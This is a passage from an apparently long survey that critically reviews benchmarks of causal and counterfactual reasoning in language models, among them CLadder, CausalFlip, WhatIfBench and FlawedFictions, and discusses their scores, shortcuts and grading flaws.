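### CRASS and e-CARE

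The most striking drops in *Caliper* are on two other tests. CRASS has 274 four-option multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something in a short scene had been different. e-CARE tests everyday knowledge of causes and effects with two options per item, and Yu and Zhou used 1,000 of its items. The large models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

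These tests have no underlying causal graph and no list of variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. The COPA item about the broken toe would become roughly "The X1 broke his X2", with the options "He got an X3 in his X4" and "He dropped an X5 on his X6". Answering the original question requires knowing that hammers are heavy and that toes are part of feet. Without the nouns, a reader can only guess from "broke" and "dropped".

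CLadder's premises state the relevant facts, so the names aren't needed to answer the questions. CRASS and e-CARE questions depend mostly on background knowledge that the names call up, so even a perfect causal reasoner would do worse without them. The larger drops on these two benchmarks therefore don't show that the models lack causal reasoning. Yu and Zhou found that e-CARE answers changed from right to wrong more often when more nouns were replaced, from 20.9% of the time with up to two replaced to 36.9% with eight or more, but loss of needed information would produce the same trend. They had no human participants, so they didn't measure how many of the altered items people could still solve.

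### CLadder scores when models can reason

Models that write out their reasoning before answering do much better on CLadder, and changing the names in the questions barely affects their scores. Vamosi tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on all 10,112 questions. Qwen3 scored 85.0% with everyday names, 84.7% with unrelated ones and 83.1% with nonsense. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.6%, 79.4% and 77.2% respectively. Both scored lower on counterfactual questions, at 71.5% and 67.9%. After the models debated the answers they disagreed on, these scores rose to about 80%.

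Results from 2026 are higher still. Clarke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a medium reasoning setting, more than 10,000 questions from each of CLadder's published sets. It scored 94.2% on the easy everyday set, 94.5% on the hard one, 94.1% on nonsense names and 95.2% on names that defy common sense. A model that relied on what it knew about vaccines should have done worse when the hard set reversed the effects. The sets have different questions, so similar averages don't prove that the model would answer each question the same way under every name, but they make a drop like the one *Caliper* found very unlikely.

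Clarke and colleagues, however, think the high scores probably come from patterns in how CLadder writes its questions, which models could have learned because the questions have been public since 2023. Many treatment-effect questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". For collider-bias questions, CLadder's code sets the answer based only on whether the question includes "not". To test how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees, on features such as question length, the first few numbers and the presence of certain phrases. It got 87% right. They also gave four open language models extra training on published CLadder questions. After 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%, including one with only three billion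 parameters that had started at 52%.

All of these patterns in the generator's output remain when the names change. A model that had learned them would score about the same with everyday, odd and nonsense names, so *Caliper*'s method cannot detect this kind of shortcut.

The scores by type of question make it unlikely, however, that the patterns explain everything.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
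|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Collider-bias questions have the crudest pattern, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find them easiest, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, got them wrong more often than any other type. On counterfactuals in which fixed rules determine each outcome, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both reasoning models got more than 90% right. A language model can learn subtler patterns than a random forest, so training on CLadder may still have helped. But reasoning added 13 points to GPT-5.5's overall score and 9 to GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is hard to explain if the models had only memorized the patterns.

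Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the description of the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing all the probabilities still left them 11 to 21 points above chance, although Clarke and colleagues would have expected 50%. That expectation seems too strict, because a competent reasoner could also answer collider questions without numbers and could often guess the direction of an effect from everyday variable names. The numbers can also reveal the graph. If a question gives separate recovery rates for mild and severe cases, and then the share of severe cases, a reader can more or less infer that severity matters. As with Srikanth and Rudinger's sentence pairs, doing well without a piece of information doesn't show that a model ignores it when it is there.

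Another of their experiments is harder to explain away. They removed single tokens from questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2, apparently with reasoning turned off. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took the model from always right to almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several words brought it close to 100%. With 100 runs of each version, these swings are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% overall without reasoning and 91.7% with it, so such instability may be much rarer when the model reasons, but that needs testing.

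Clarke and colleagues also cite results on CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. They interpret this as a failure to generalise. But such similar scores across several generations of very different models could equally mean that the models gave the same answer to nearly every question, or that something was wrong with the prompt or the scoring. The share of "yes" answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

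The evidence from 2026 suggests that everyday names no longer matter much on CLadder for models that can reason. Testing whether these models use the causal structure or the regularities of the question generator requires questions altered so that the correct answer changes.

### Defining a concept and applying it

A tester can vary the task as well as the wording. Someone who knows what a haiku is should be able to define it, recognise one and supply a missing line, and those answers should be consistent with each other. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' answers are consistent across tasks like these.

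Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument with why exams work on people. They treat a person's interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a short list of questions can rule out every wrong interpretation a person is likely to hold. The researchers call such a list a keystone. A model may have wrong interpretations that no person would have, and it can then answer every keystone question correctly while still marking other examples incorrectly. The researchers call these errors potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

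In the main test, the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined. The literary tasks included judging whether two words form a slant (imperfect) rhyme and filling in the hidden part of a haiku. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

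Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. Judging is a yes-or-no task, so they doubled its error rate to make guessing score 1. The models got about 27% of the judging questions wrong, which means they erred less often in judging than in writing or editing, despite the higher reported rate.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the results from Mancoridis and colleagues, who graded the definitions and written literary examples themselves. They also didn't test people who could define the concepts on the same tasks, and instead gave examples of errors they believe such people wouldn't make. Many people can define iambic pentameter but would struggle to write a sonnet in it. Rhyme and syllable counts are also hard for a system that receives text in chunks, so a faulty haiku may reflect a problem with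 sound and spelling rather than with the concept. This explanation is less convincing when a system misjudges an example of the sunk cost fallacy, because that task doesn't depend on spelling.

In another of their tests, which needs no outside grader, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. The share of cases in which a model contradicted itself, which is half its published score, was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Reasoning didn't help everywhere, since DeepSeek-R1 had one of the two worst rates for editing.

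An automated version, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, gave a rate of 0.62, which corresponds to disagreement in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. But the method counts every mistake as a conceptual failure. In one example, Claude works out correctly that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects that answer when grading it. Claude could have misunderstood what third cousins are or miscounted the generations. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates can't be used to judge the best systems of December 2026.

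### Repeating easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of very easy questions that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The test has 544 prompts in families of four, and 18 models answered each prompt several times. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Changing the objects can change the right answer, so the test is a little broader than rewording and checks whether a model can do the same simple task every time.

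The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and they solved every family when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The worst of the models that Kelly and colleagues plot scored 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every family at least once. An average over single attempts doesn't show this unreliability, and neither would a rewording test that ran each version only once.

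Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a layperson would find the failure absurd. Looking for weak spots is sensible in a test of reliability, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be on an ordinary sample of easy questions.

The exam also has little to do with causes or stories. Only two of the 136 families, eight prompts in all, test causal or counterfactual reasoning, so one wrong answer changes the score on those prompts by 12.5 points. Image tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text.

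## Changing the facts and asking what follows

Rewording tests miss a system that ignores the facts, so testers also make small changes to the facts that must change the correct answer. Suppose a barn burned down after a lamp fell into the straw, and the system is asked whether the barn would still be standing if the lamp had stayed on its hook. The correct answer is yes. If one added sentence says that lightning also struck the barn that night, the correct answer becomes no, because the barn would have burned anyway. A system that relies on the familiar link between lamps and barn fires will answer yes both times.

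*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes a common error in which language models treat a cause as necessary even when another cause would have been enough. The paper offers this as a reason for building a test, not as a finding.

### Pearl's three steps

In the barn story, the barn burns if the lamp falls, lightning strikes, or both. Pearl's method for counterfactuals first infers the unobserved conditions from what happened, then makes the change, and finally recomputes the outcome. The first step matters when some conditions are unobserved. Suppose that on stormy nights the lamp falls 20% of the time and lightning strikes the barn 10% of the time, independently. The barn burned on such a night, and nobody knows why. Would it still have burned if the owner had fastened the lamp?

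1. **Infer.** At least one of the two causes occurs on 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 28% of stormy nights. Given the fire, the chance that lightning struck is 0.1 / 0.28, or about 36%.
2. **Change.** Set the lamp to "did not fall" and leave the lightning as inferred, since fastening a lamp doesn't affect the weather.
3. **Recompute.** The barn now burns only if lightning struck, so the answer is 36%.

Someone who skips the first step gets 10%, which is the right answer to the intervention question of how likely a fire is on some future stormy night if the owner fastens the lamp. The counterfactual and intervention answers are the same if a neighbour saw the lamp fall. The fall explains the fire, so the fire is no longer evidence of lightning, and the counterfactual answer drops to 10%.

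Setting a fact also differs from learning it. An investigator who *learns* that the lamp never fell must conclude that lightning struck, because the barn did burn. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a classic example from philosophy. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *had not* shot Kennedy, and he was acting alone, Kennedy would have lived. A system that confuses the two questions will answer the second by saying that someone else would have shot Kennedy.

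### Tests that skip the first step

Researchers often call any task with an unusual premise "counterfactual". In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed a rule in each of eleven familiar tasks. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of the time could still solve many of the altered problems, but they did consistently worse than under the usual rules. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that the models relied partly on how often a procedure appeared in their training data. But people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that a system has no general rule for addition.

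Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object that tasks like these involve no counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense. The question states the new rule, so the model can solve it as a fresh problem without inferring anything about the past. Their own test hides a value inside a short program. One of their functions picks a whole number r between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the function returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If an input of 20 gave 23, r must have been 3, so an input of 10 would have given −7.

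An easier version of each problem reveals r, which makes the problem an intervention question. In October 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues reported that strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were 25% to 40% less accurate on the harder version than on the easier one. They attribute this to the inference step, where they saw models fail consistently. Part of the drop may also come from the strictest scoring, which requires the model to list every possible outcome. Some of the functions return only the remainder after a division, so several hidden values can fit the evidence. A model might understand that what happened limits the possible values of r and still miss one of them.

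Splitting a counterfactual into parts can help locate such failures. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, test separately whether a model can identify the variables, work out which affect which, spot the change and determine the result. In their example, a student from a low-income family gets no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would study nine hours and score 85. Family income stays fixed, but study time has to change because tutoring affects it. On the CRASS questions, GPT-4o scored 92.5 out of 100 for identifying the cause to be changed and 78.5 for identifying the variables between cause and outcome, so some wrong answers may start with a missed intermediate step.

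The tutoring example also leaves out Pearl's first step. It calculates the new score from income, tutoring and study time alone. It doesn't use the student's actual score of 78, even though that score might show that the student is unusually good or bad at exams.

### Scoring by pairs

When paired questions have opposite answers, testers can give credit only if a system gets both right, as Elazar and colleagues did with the Winograd sentences. If each pair has one "yes" and one "no", a system that always answers "yes" gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs. A system that guesses each answer at random gets a quarter of the pairs on average (½ × ½).

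If a system gets a share p of the items right, the share of pairs it gets entirely right is between 2p − 1 and p. With an item score of 80%, for example, the pair score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is lowest when every wrong answer falls in a different pair, as happens when a system gives both twins the same answer. RoBERTa's score on the Winograd pairs was exactly at this minimum.

Overall rates can also hide errors in individual cases. If the lamp was necessary for five of ten fires, and a model labels it necessary only for the other five, the model gets the rate right but is wrong about every fire. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore scores judgments of necessity case by case.

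A test needs both pairs with opposite answers and pairs whose answer stays the same. A system that answers "it would have burned anyway" whenever a story mentions lightning will get the barn pair right. It would fail on a third story in which lightning hits a tree in the next valley.

### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of questions that keep the events the same but change what is asked about them. One pair asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season (no) and whether monsoon season causes both (yes). If every pair followed this pattern, a model could learn the answer from the form of the question, so half of the pairs reverse the answers. One of these asks whether typing practice increases typing speed during city budget week (yes) and whether city budget week causes both (no).

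Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. They expected a model that relies on similar wording to repeat the learned answer, which would be wrong there. The test has 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures.

| Structure | No extra training | Trained on answers | Trained on reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
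| Common cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% |

The model scored about the same after training on answers as before, which suggests that it learned very little from them. Wang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that it relied on wording, but this is less likely, because a model that copied each answer from the twin would score close to zero.

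Something simpler than causal reasoning could also explain the high scores. In the reversed pairs, one of the three events has nothing to do with the others, as with city budget week and typing. A model can tell the two kinds of pair apart by detecting whether all three events belong together, then get the answer from the form of the question. That would be word association, which the test was meant to penalise. Irrelevant sentences placed before the reasoning in the training examples also cut accuracy by 16 points on average, so the trained model was still sensitive to wording. The published scores are for single questions, not pairs. They also come from one three-billion-parameter model, so they can't be extended to the large systems of December 2026.

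### Longer chains of causes

Testers can also make the causal path longer. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, ICML 2025) does this with a puzzle about a party. Each guest is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. The model has to say whether Celine is happy, and then whether she would be if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies.

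From many such answers, the researchers estimated how often one guest's happiness is both necessary and sufficient for another's. In this puzzle, these probabilities multiply along the chain. As a hypothetical example, if Xinyu's happiness determines Celine's in 50% of cases and Celine's determines Yasmin's in 40%, then Xinyu's determines Yasmin's in 20%. The probability estimated from a model's answers about the whole chain should therefore match the product of the probabilities estimated from its answers about each link.

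Of seven models, only OpenAI's o1 was both correct and consistent. The chain runs from Xinyu to Yasmin, and none of the other models' 1,000 estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin came within 10% of the true value. For every model except o1, errors grew as the path became more complex. That growth is weak evidence of pattern matching, because a sound reasoner that gets each step right 95% of the time will get six steps in a row right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

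When GPT-4o had two solved examples in the prompt, multiplying its answers about the parts gave a result close to the truth more than 95% of the time, but its direct answers about the whole chain were still wrong. It apparently got the parts right but failed to combine them. Maasch and colleagues used a single toy problem to demonstrate their method, not to compare models thoroughly.

They also point out that a model can be consistent and wrong. Its estimate of the whole chain's effect could be twice the true value and still exactly equal the product of its estimates for the parts.

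### Checking a model against itself

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no labelled answers. The model answers a question, changes one fact in the question and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 are OLED. It then changed the scenario so that a promotion sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again.

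The check takes little effort and can also filter out inconsistent answers. Lin and colleagues had small open models retry until their first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most of the models' scores on school maths problems with an added condition, but results on altered programming problems were mixed.

As a measure of causal reasoning, the check has a serious gap because it doesn't test the middle answer, the only one that requires working out the effect of a change. A system that answers "5" to everything passes every time, and so does one that copies its first answer into the third step. Lin and colleagues give an example in which Randolph, aged 55, will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, who is 50. Otherwise the answer is 0. A small Llama model treated 55 as greater than 63 and answered 55. It answered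 "cannot be determined" to the changed question and 55 again to the third, so it passed with a wrong answer. The researchers had deliberately overtrained this model on the check to see how it would fail.

A model can also fail the check without miscalculating. Phi-4 worked out that a collection of 62 toys included 14 bouncy balls, then that a collection of 70 would include 22. To restore the original question, it set the total back to 62, but it also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six, and so correctly got 16. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure of causal reasoning because the model didn't undo its own change, but it could equally be a failure to write the question properly. They also suggest that models with higher accuracy than consistency on school maths have memorised the problems, but badly restored questions would produce the same gap.

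Running the three steps in separate sessions, which Lin and colleagues suggest for sensitive uses, would stop the model from copying its first answer. It wouldn't catch a system that always answers "5". To catch that, the tester needs to know at least that the second answer should differ from the first, which brings back some of the labelling the method was meant to avoid.

### WhatIfBench

Many real what-if questions have no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 of them from sources such as Quora and the *xkcd* What If series for a test called WhatIfBench. Six models wrote free-form answers to questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%. The lowest score was 51.99%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

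The final score is the average of a process score and a rubric score, on which GPT-5.5 got 65.94% and 63.31% respectively. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into separate claims, lists the causal links between them, and checks whether the answer explicitly supports each link. The score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, and the average is converted to a percentage.

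The process score measures whether an answer states its links, so a false link can earn full marks. An answer claiming that without the Moon the tides would grow and make the seas boil would get full marks if it stated the connection clearly. An answer that left out an obvious link would lose marks, because graders are told to ignore outside knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether causal claims are true in the real world.

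The score is hard to interpret even as a measure of clarity. GPT-5.4 extracts the links from each answer and rejects between about a third and nearly half of them, depending on the model that wrote the answer. People who checked the extraction accepted 89% to 92% of the links. The grading instructions describe GPT-5.4 as "adversarially strict" and set "no" as its default answer, so much of the third missing from GPT-5.5's score may reflect strict grading rather than gaps in its reasoning.

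The rubric score is a better measure of content, but it also depends on covering topics that aren't in the question. One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The model, told to answer carefully and directly, discussed pilot shortages, resistance from commanders and the effect on women's rights after the war. It got 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it didn't explain what earlier change in American history could have made the policy possible. It also lost marks for not comparing the case with Soviet women pilots. Both additions would improve an essay, but leaving them out doesn't show that a model can't follow causes to their effects.

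The six models rank in nearly the same order on WhatIfBench as on a general index of model ability (rank correlation 0.94), so the benchmark may largely measure the ability to write thorough answers, though six models are too few to settle this.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same models on CounterBench. The models scored between 77% and 86%, with GPT-5.5 at 83.57%, while Clarke and colleagues reported scores near 50% on that benchmark. Given the higher scores, the lower ones more likely came from the prompt, the scoring or the choice of questions than from a general inability to handle counterfactuals.

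### Problems with model graders

WhatIfBench depends on a model grader, a language model that marks another model's free-form answers. The most obvious worry is favouritism, since GPT-5.4 marked GPT-5.5, a model from its own family, and put it first. To check this, Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 mark all six models again. The ranking stayed the same, and final scores moved by 0.63 points on average. GPT-5.5's score rose slightly to 65.06%, so favouritism by GPT-5.4 doesn't explain the lead.

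The overlap is closer still in *CoBe*, which tests whether models can rewrite short stories after a change. Claude Opus 4.7 both took the test and graded every model's answers, including its own. It scored 52.4%, behind GPT-5.4 Pro at 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.7%. Raghavan and colleagues report that Claude's grades agreed closely with those of three human raters. Its third place doesn't suggest that it favoured itself, but without a second grader we can't tell whether it would otherwise have placed lower.

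Agreement between two graders shows that the marks are repeatable, but not that they measure the right thing. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the same instructions as GPT-5.4, so it would give the same credit to a clearly stated falsehood. Two models trained on similar text may also share misconceptions about history or physics. A grader that can't work out the consequences of a change is unlikely to notice when another model gets them wrong.

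Human marks are a partial check on this. The grader's rubric scores correlated at 0.875 with people's, compared with 0.921 between people. When only the order of the answers counted, the figures were 0.726 and 0.888, so the grader was less reliable at deciding which of two answers was better. If the human markers also follow the rubric, their agreement can't show whether the rubric measures the right things.

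A more direct check is to give the grader answers with known faults. Wang and colleagues did this with answers that only restated the question, which scored 6.04%, close to the minimum of 5%. But such answers are easy to reject. A harder test would reverse one causal link in a good answer, keep the prose just as fluent and explicit, and see whether the score falls. The process score should hardly change, given the instructions for assigning it.

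## Stories built around known causes and planted errors

WhatIfBench needed a model grader because nobody had decided in advance what would have followed from each change. A tester who builds the story can decide this before it is written. She plans a chain of causes, such as a drought that ruins a harvest and so bankrupts a mill, then writes a text that states each link or has a model write it. The right answers come from her plan, so marking takes no judgment. She can also tell the same events in a different order, or replace a likely link with an unlikely one, while keeping everything else the same. If accuracy falls, she knows which change caused it.

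### Causes told backwards

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used this method with about 2,500 stories and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A model listed everyday events, and the researchers joined a few at random into a chain. The model then wrote a sentence for each link, either from first cause to last effect or in reverse.

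In one causal chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The reversed story opens with the fundraiser, which the wine tasting made possible, and then goes back to the exhibition, which led to the tasting by drawing a sophisticated crowd. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly.

Some of the authors, who had not been told the chains, worked out the one correct order in 98 of 100 randomly chosen stories. Unlike ordinary readers, they knew that each story hid a chain, but the check shows that the text did contain the answer.

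The models did very well when causes came first. They did much worse on reversed stories, especially long ones, where they often mistook the event mentioned first for the cause. Yang and colleagues had suspected that existing tests reward this habit. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor including three solved examples in the prompt helped much, though the answer to all three examples was "yes", so they didn't show when to answer "no".

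Other stories presented causes before effects, but the causal links clashed with background knowledge. For example, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her happier, which sharpens her mind. GPT-4o did poorly on these too. Yamin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with real causal claims from CauseNet, a database drawn from Wikipedia and other web pages. They collected 100 stories with links that the model considered atypical and 100 without. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows.

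| Source of the sentences | Story and background knowledge | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Chain extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Agree | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | Clash | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Taken from the web | Agree | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Taken from the web | Clash | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Errors in the answer key may partly explain the lower scores on web sentences. One chain runs from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. In the web version, the rejection that follows from bad credit is a lender turning down a loan, but the rejection that leads to anger comes from a sentence about bullies with abusive upbringings. A careful reader would deny that the bankruptcy caused the anger and would be marked wrong.

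### Extracting the chain first

For the last column of the table, the researchers asked the model to arrange the events in a causal chain, then checked which of the two events came earlier in it, instead of asking the causal question directly. This removed most of the errors. It worked as well on the reversed stories as on stories told in causal order, even though GPT-4o's direct answers often contradicted the chain it had extracted from the same text. GPT-4o could evidently find the order of causes but often didn't use it when answering, which looks more like a failure of performance than of competence.

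When Yamin and colleagues asked the question again and gave the model both its own chain and the story, the improvement on reversed stories disappeared entirely. They conjecture that building the chain forces the model to process the entire text, and that the model returns to the shortcut when it is given the story again.

This may be right, but the two conditions also differ in who drew the conclusion. The researchers took the answer directly from the chain when only the chain counted, but the model had to draw the conclusion itself when the story was included again. Having the model answer from the chain alone would separate the two explanations, but that was not among the five methods they compared.

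The extraction prompt for the CauseNet stories also made the task easier. It named every event and specified a single chain, so the model only had to put them in order. One story links streambank erosion to higher prices through a chain of events. A model that answers directly has to decide whether such a remote link counts as causing, a judgment that sorting the events avoids. Extraction gave little benefit on CauseNet stories with branching causes, where sorting is not enough. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026.

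### Planted contradictions

A tester can also add a contradiction to a story and check whether the system detects it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) did this with fairy tales, myths and other short stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. GPT-4o divided each story into three acts and listed the facts established in the first. The researchers kept facts of middling importance, because changing a trivial fact has no effect on the story and changing a central one can make it nonsensical. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the story as if the chosen fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, which contradicted it.

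In one story, Old Man Eckert lives alone and never talks about his own affairs. In the altered version, after he disappears, his neighbours trade theories based on personal stories he had told them over the years. The new sentence is ordinary by itself, and a reader notices the error only by remembering that Eckert was private.

The FlawedFictions test has 414 stories, averaging 731 words. Half are unaltered, and the other 207 contain a planted error that passed two checks. First, GPT-4o had to find a contradiction in the altered lines in at least four of five attempts. Then at least three people judged each remaining story, and a majority had to agree that the error was real. They accepted about 70% of the stories they judged.

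In one task, the system must determine whether the story contains a contradiction. In the other, it must also identify at least one sentence that contains the error and at least one that the error contradicts. A separate set has 200 stories of about 1,200 to 4,000 words each.

| | Detecting, short stories | Locating, short stories | Detecting, longer stories | Locating, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
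| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The human score comes from nine undergraduates who gave three answers on each of 50 stories. A sample that small could easily be off by seven points or more, so the tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only approximate. Claude found more of the flawed stories than the students did (83% versus 64%), but it was right less often when it reported an error (73% versus 84%). Models sometimes mistook a character's bluff, or the magic in a fairy tale, for an error by the author.

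On the longer stories, o1 scored highest, at 0.61, and its score for locating errors was barely above that of a system that always answers "no error".

Some of the false alarms turned out to be real errors. Ahuja and colleagues asked people to check the contradictions that models had reported in unaltered stories, and the checkers upheld 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini. The researchers left these stories out of the final scores. A stronger model might find other real errors that nobody has checked, and reporting them would lower its score.

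### A possible shortcut in FlawedFictions

GPT-4-turbo wrote passages in every flawed story and in none of the sound ones, which are unaltered originals. A system could therefore tell the two apart by spotting modern phrasing in an old tale, much as the Story Cloze classifier used the style of the wrong endings, or by recognising the original text. Ahuja and colleagues considered this risk, but they argue that the models they tested weren't relying on such cues, because the models flagged so many errors in unaltered stories.

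That argument doesn't cover a model trained on the test. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 70% of the stories by rewarding right answers. Its accuracy on about 62 held-out stories rose from 57% to 89%. A version also rewarded for brevity reached 94% with replies of only six tokens. A cue in the wording is a more plausible explanation for these results than better reading, though the evidence is indirect. Training on about 290 stories seems unlikely to have made a seven-billion-parameter model a far better reader than the English students. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached only 60% with the same method, so the cue, if there is one, isn't equally easy for every model to learn.

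Training on stories that are all partly model-written would help settle the question. Ahuja and colleagues released two such versions of the test. In one, the stories meant to be free of errors are complete rewrites, with the changed fact carried through from the first act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on it as on the original test. In the other, GPT-4o added text to explain away each planted error, and both models did much worse. They may have reacted to the apparent contradiction and ignored the explanation. But no human readers checked GPT-4o's additions, so these may also have failed to fix the errors.

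Nobody appears to have published FlawedFictions scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how reliably these models would notice an error as subtle as the one about Eckert.

### Rewriting what follows from a change

The kind of rewriting that GPT-4-turbo did for FlawedFictions can also serve as a test. In 2019, Lianhui Qin and colleagues introduced a task in which a system gets a story of about five sentences and a change to an early event. It must revise the ending to fit the change and keep everything the change doesn't affect. If Anna's brother had put out the stove, the system would have to remove the fire and the quarrel but keep Anna's shop and her rival. As in Pearl's method for counterfactuals, the system has to work out which later events depend on the change.

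Many different endings could be right, so marking is harder than for a yes-or-no question. *CoBe*, which sets a similar task, relies on a model grader. FlawedFictions avoids the problem because people only judge whether the rewritten acts clash with the original opening. However, a sensible rewrite can then be rejected because it is compatible with the old fact.

### Small changes to false-belief stories

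A small change to a famous story can show whether a system is following the facts or repeating the usual answer. In one classic false-belief test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, without looking inside, expects chocolate. To rule out memorised answers, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

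In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered a story about a mislabeled bag of popcorn by making the bag transparent. The person in the story can now see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead them. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed when Ullman's changes removed the false belief. Scoring each original and its altered version as a pair would have exposed this failure.

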